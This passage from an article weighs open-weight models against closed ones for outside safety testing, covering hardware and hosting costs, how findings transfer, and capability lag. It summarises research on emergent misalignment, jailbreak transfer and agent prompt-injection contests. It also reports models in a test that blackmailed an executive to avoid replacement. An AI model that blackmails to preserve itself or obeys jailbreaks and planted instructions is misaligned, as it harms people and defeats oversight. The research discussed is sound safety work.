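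Government rules may matter more than licences. In October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted federal civilian agencies' purchases involving DeepSeek and its models. Brand and Lambert say it is unclear how the order treats models that others have retrained or built with DeepSeek's outputs, so a laboratory working under a federal contract should ask whether the order covers the models it uses. China's commerce ministry has proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. A stricter rule could slow the supply of new models, but people would still have the ones they had already downloaded.

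### What the hardware costs

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and users can compress it to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. Eight data-centre processors with 80 GB each have 640 GB in total, which leaves 140 GB for conversations in progress. If each processor rents for $2 to $3 an hour, all eight cost $16 to $24 an hour.

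Real files are somewhat bigger than this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56 TB download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. At that ratio, the trillion-parameter model takes 557 GB and leaves only 83 GB free.

The table applies the same assumed rent to current models. The size of GLM 5.2 and the processor count for Kimi K3 come from the computing company Yotta Labs (2026). The other processor counts are estimates that leave some memory free.

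| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Processors | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (Nvidia) | 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 | $2–3 |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 251 GB | 4 | $8–12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 4 | $8–12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 8 | $16–24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 64 or more | $128–192 or more |

Twenty processors could hold Kimi K3's file, so Yotta Labs' figure is probably for a service with many users. A research group willing to wait longer for results might manage with fewer than that figure.

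These models use only some of their parameters for each token, about 40 billion of GLM 5.2's 753 billion. That makes them faster, but all the parameters still have to be in memory.

If the eight-processor machine finishes one attempt per second by handling many at once, the medical study's 30,000 attempts would take a little over eight hours and cost $133 to $200. The larger expense is the time the machine is on but not producing data. A week of installing software and fixing errors costs $2,700 to $4,000 if nobody switches the machine off, more than the whole test would cost on Claude Fable 5.2.

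### Small, hosted and retrained models

Most groups can avoid that expense by paying a company to host the open model. For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, and double that at peak times (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The 30,000 attempts would cost $27, compared with $1,680 on Fable 5.2. Renting the eight-processor machine would be cheaper only if it could finish more than about five to seven attempts a second.

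At these prices, outsiders can look for much rarer failures. Three million attempts, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, would cost about $2,700. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million tokens for rereading cached text, so a 50-step agent run would cost about five cents. Looking for an agent failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would cost about $1,600, compared with about $105,000 on Fable 5.2.

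A hosted model has some of the same problems as a closed one. The host has terms of service, can close a tester's account and can change the model, as DeepSeek did. It may also compress the weights or configure them badly. Moonshot publishes a tool, Kimi Vendor Verifier, for checking how faithfully other companies run its models. But if several companies host the model, a tester who loses one account can switch to another host. She can also download the weights to check a surprising result. Brand and Lambert expect hosting to get even cheaper because DeepSeek has released its own software for running models efficiently.

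Small models suit people with no budget. Brand and Lambert say that Nemotron 3.5 Super can run at home on a powerful laptop. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best models.

Retraining a model needs far more memory than running it, because the software must store the planned changes to every parameter as well as the parameters themselves. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, or two processors. A trillion-parameter model needs 16,000 GB, or 200 processors, which together cost $400 to $600 an hour. Researchers can save most of this memory by freezing the original model and training a small add-on, but outsiders still do most of their retraining on small models.

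| Way of working | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small model at home | Electricity, for someone with a suitable computer | Too weak for many agent tasks |
| Large model on a rented machine | $133–200 for 30,000 attempts, plus setup | Needs technical skill; idle hours are expensive |
| Hosted open model | $27–54 for 30,000 attempts | The host can change the model or close the account |
| Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model | $4–6 an hour | The results describe a modified model that few people use |

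### Do the findings carry over to closed models?

The best evidence that open-weight models can stand in for closed ones comes from research on how misbehaviour arises. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's retraining service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, showed the same effect more weakly.

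Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, then used other training data to produce the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, at rates of up to 40%. Members of that group also found a pattern in an open model's internal activity that they could suppress to reduce the misbehaviour. At about the same time, OpenAI, which has access to GPT-4o's internals, found a comparable pattern there. Outsiders could therefore learn about the effect in a closed model by studying open ones, including roughly how it worked, but the open models were a poor guide to how often it occurred.

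Particular attacks carry over to closed models less reliably. In 2023 Zou and colleagues developed an automated attack on small open models and tried it on closed ones. It worked on Google's PaLM 2 about two-thirds of the time and on Anthropic's Claude 2 about 2% of the time. It worked most often on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, perhaps because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

The more recent *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) supports that explanation. The researchers tried 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to carry over if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models processed harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model on another's harmless answers made more jailbreaks carry over between them. All 20 models were open, so applying the result to Claude or GPT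 is an inference, and outsiders can't measure how similar a closed model is internally to an open one. Still, an open model that has learned from the closed model's outputs may be a better substitute, when the developer discloses that. The study of subliminal learning by Anthropic's fellows is consistent with this, since a trait in that study spread only between models with a common origin.

Attacks on agents seem to carry over between models more widely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and attacks that beat one agent often beat others. A model's size and ability had little to do with how well it resisted. A tester who finds a flaw in an open model therefore can't be sure whether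 a larger closed model has it too.

Failure rates are the hardest result to carry over from open models to closed ones. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 open and closed models in a fictional company, where each received information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, blackmailed the executive in 79% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Claude Opus 4 in 96%. Testing only DeepSeek-R1 would therefore have given a good estimate for GPT-4.1. But Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also open, resorted to blackmail in only 12% of runs, even after the researchers adapted the scenario to it, so someone who had tested only that model would have thought the problem minor.

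The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre found a much larger difference in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The reference models for the evaluation as a whole included OpenAI's open gpt-oss, so the difference may have more to do with each company's safety training than with openness. A group that used R1-0528 to estimate how often the American models complied would still have overestimated by a factor of about 12.

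Even two versions of one model can differ a lot. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, but its share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test was 8.3%, down from 23.4% for K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Since the rate fell by almost two-thirds between two models from the same company, there is little reason to expect it to match another company's.

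Open models can still make it cheaper to test a closed one. Suppose the university group writes 60,000 medical questions and runs them on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for $54. It then sends only the 3,000 that got the worst answers to Fable 5.2, for $168. If Fable fails on one question in 10,000 overall, and half of those failures are among the 3,000, it fails on 1 in 1,000 of those. The group therefore has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure for a total of $222. Testing Fable alone would take 30,000 attempts and $1,680 to reach the same chance.

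The saving depends on the two models having similar weaknesses. If DeepSeek's mistakes are unrelated to Fable's, the 3,000 questions are no better than a random sample, and the chance of seeing a failure is only 26%. The group also can't report 1 in 1,000 as Fable's failure rate, since it chose the hardest questions. It would have to multiply that rate by 5%, the share of questions it kept, to get a minimum of 1 in 20,000 for the full set. The group still needs Anthropic's permission if the questions are jailbreaks.

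### How far open models lag behind

The best open models are about four to seven months behind the best released closed ones, depending on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and at about seven on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests, the lag averaged four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

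The lag may be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without making the model equally good at new problems. A tester who writes her own questions should therefore expect the longer lag.

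These figures also describe the past better than the present. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. GLM 5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to match it. Models that companies are still testing internally may be even further ahead.

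Developers can also deliberately make an open-weight model less capable than their methods allow. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that releasing it wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. Constantin reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. A tester who judged Moonshot's methods by the released model would underestimate what those methods can produce.

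### What an open model cannot show

Closed products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine a model with safety classifiers, search and other tools, a memory of earlier conversations, and systems that monitor for misuse. Anthropic has also sent some requests made to Fable to a different model. The university group could add its own classifier and memory to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and learn a lot about how such parts interact, but it couldn't learn whether Anthropic's classifier blocks a particular question or how quickly OpenAI detects an attacker.

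How GPT-6.2 Astra answers a worried parent also depends on the examples OpenAI chose and the behaviour it rewarded in training, most of which it hasn't published. An open model with the same benchmark scores may have learned from quite different examples.

If the best open model has a dangerous capability, a stronger closed model probably has it too once someone gets past its safeguards. But an open model's failure is only weak evidence that a closed model half a year ahead would also fail. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working one-click exploits. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. This is alarming regardless of what closed models can do, because anyone can download GLM.

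Flaws in open models are also harder to fix. OpenAI can retrain a model and replace the old one on its servers for every customer. Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies, and users can strip the safeguards from either version. A red teamer who finds a serious flaw may therefore do more good by warning the people it affects, such as Firefox's developers, than by waiting for the model's maker to fix it.

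### When an open model is enough

Supporters of open models can argue that most safety research is about how language models behave in general, and that outsiders can study this better with full access to GLM than with a restricted account at Anthropic. They can publish everything, and anyone can check it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with dangerous biology filtered out of the data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material. No outsider could have run that experiment on a closed model, and the result gives others a way to judge Moonshot's decision to cut hacking material.

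The opposing argument is that researchers should test the products people use, because those are the products that can hurt them. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gives dangerous advice, a careful study of a different model doesn't warn the chatbot's users or oblige its developer to respond. A company could also cite open models as a reason not to let outsiders test its own. Closed models also get less scrutiny when security researchers give up on them after being blocked.

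Both arguments are right, but for different questions. An open model is usually the better choice for studying a mechanism or developing a new test, and checking the results on a closed model afterward is useful. A claim about a named product requires testing that product.

| Research question | Open model | Best case for using one | Best case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a type of failure arise? | Suffices | Researchers can see and change the model's internals, and patterns found in open models have matched GPT-4o's | The effect may be much stronger or weaker in a closed model |
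| Does a new test method work? | Suffices | Thousands of trial runs cost a few dollars and risk no account | A closed product's classifiers may break a test that worked without them |
| How often does a deployed product fail? | Fails, unless the product runs on that model | It can find the questions most worth sending to the product | Failure rates have differed more than tenfold between models |
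| Is a company's safety claim true? | Helps if the claim is about a method; fails if it is about a product | Outsiders can repeat the method and try to undo it | The company may have applied it differently, with other safeguards on top |
| What dangerous things can the most advanced models do? | Helps | A success shows what anyone can already do, and stronger models can probably do it too | A failure proves little, because closed models are four to seven months ahead or more |
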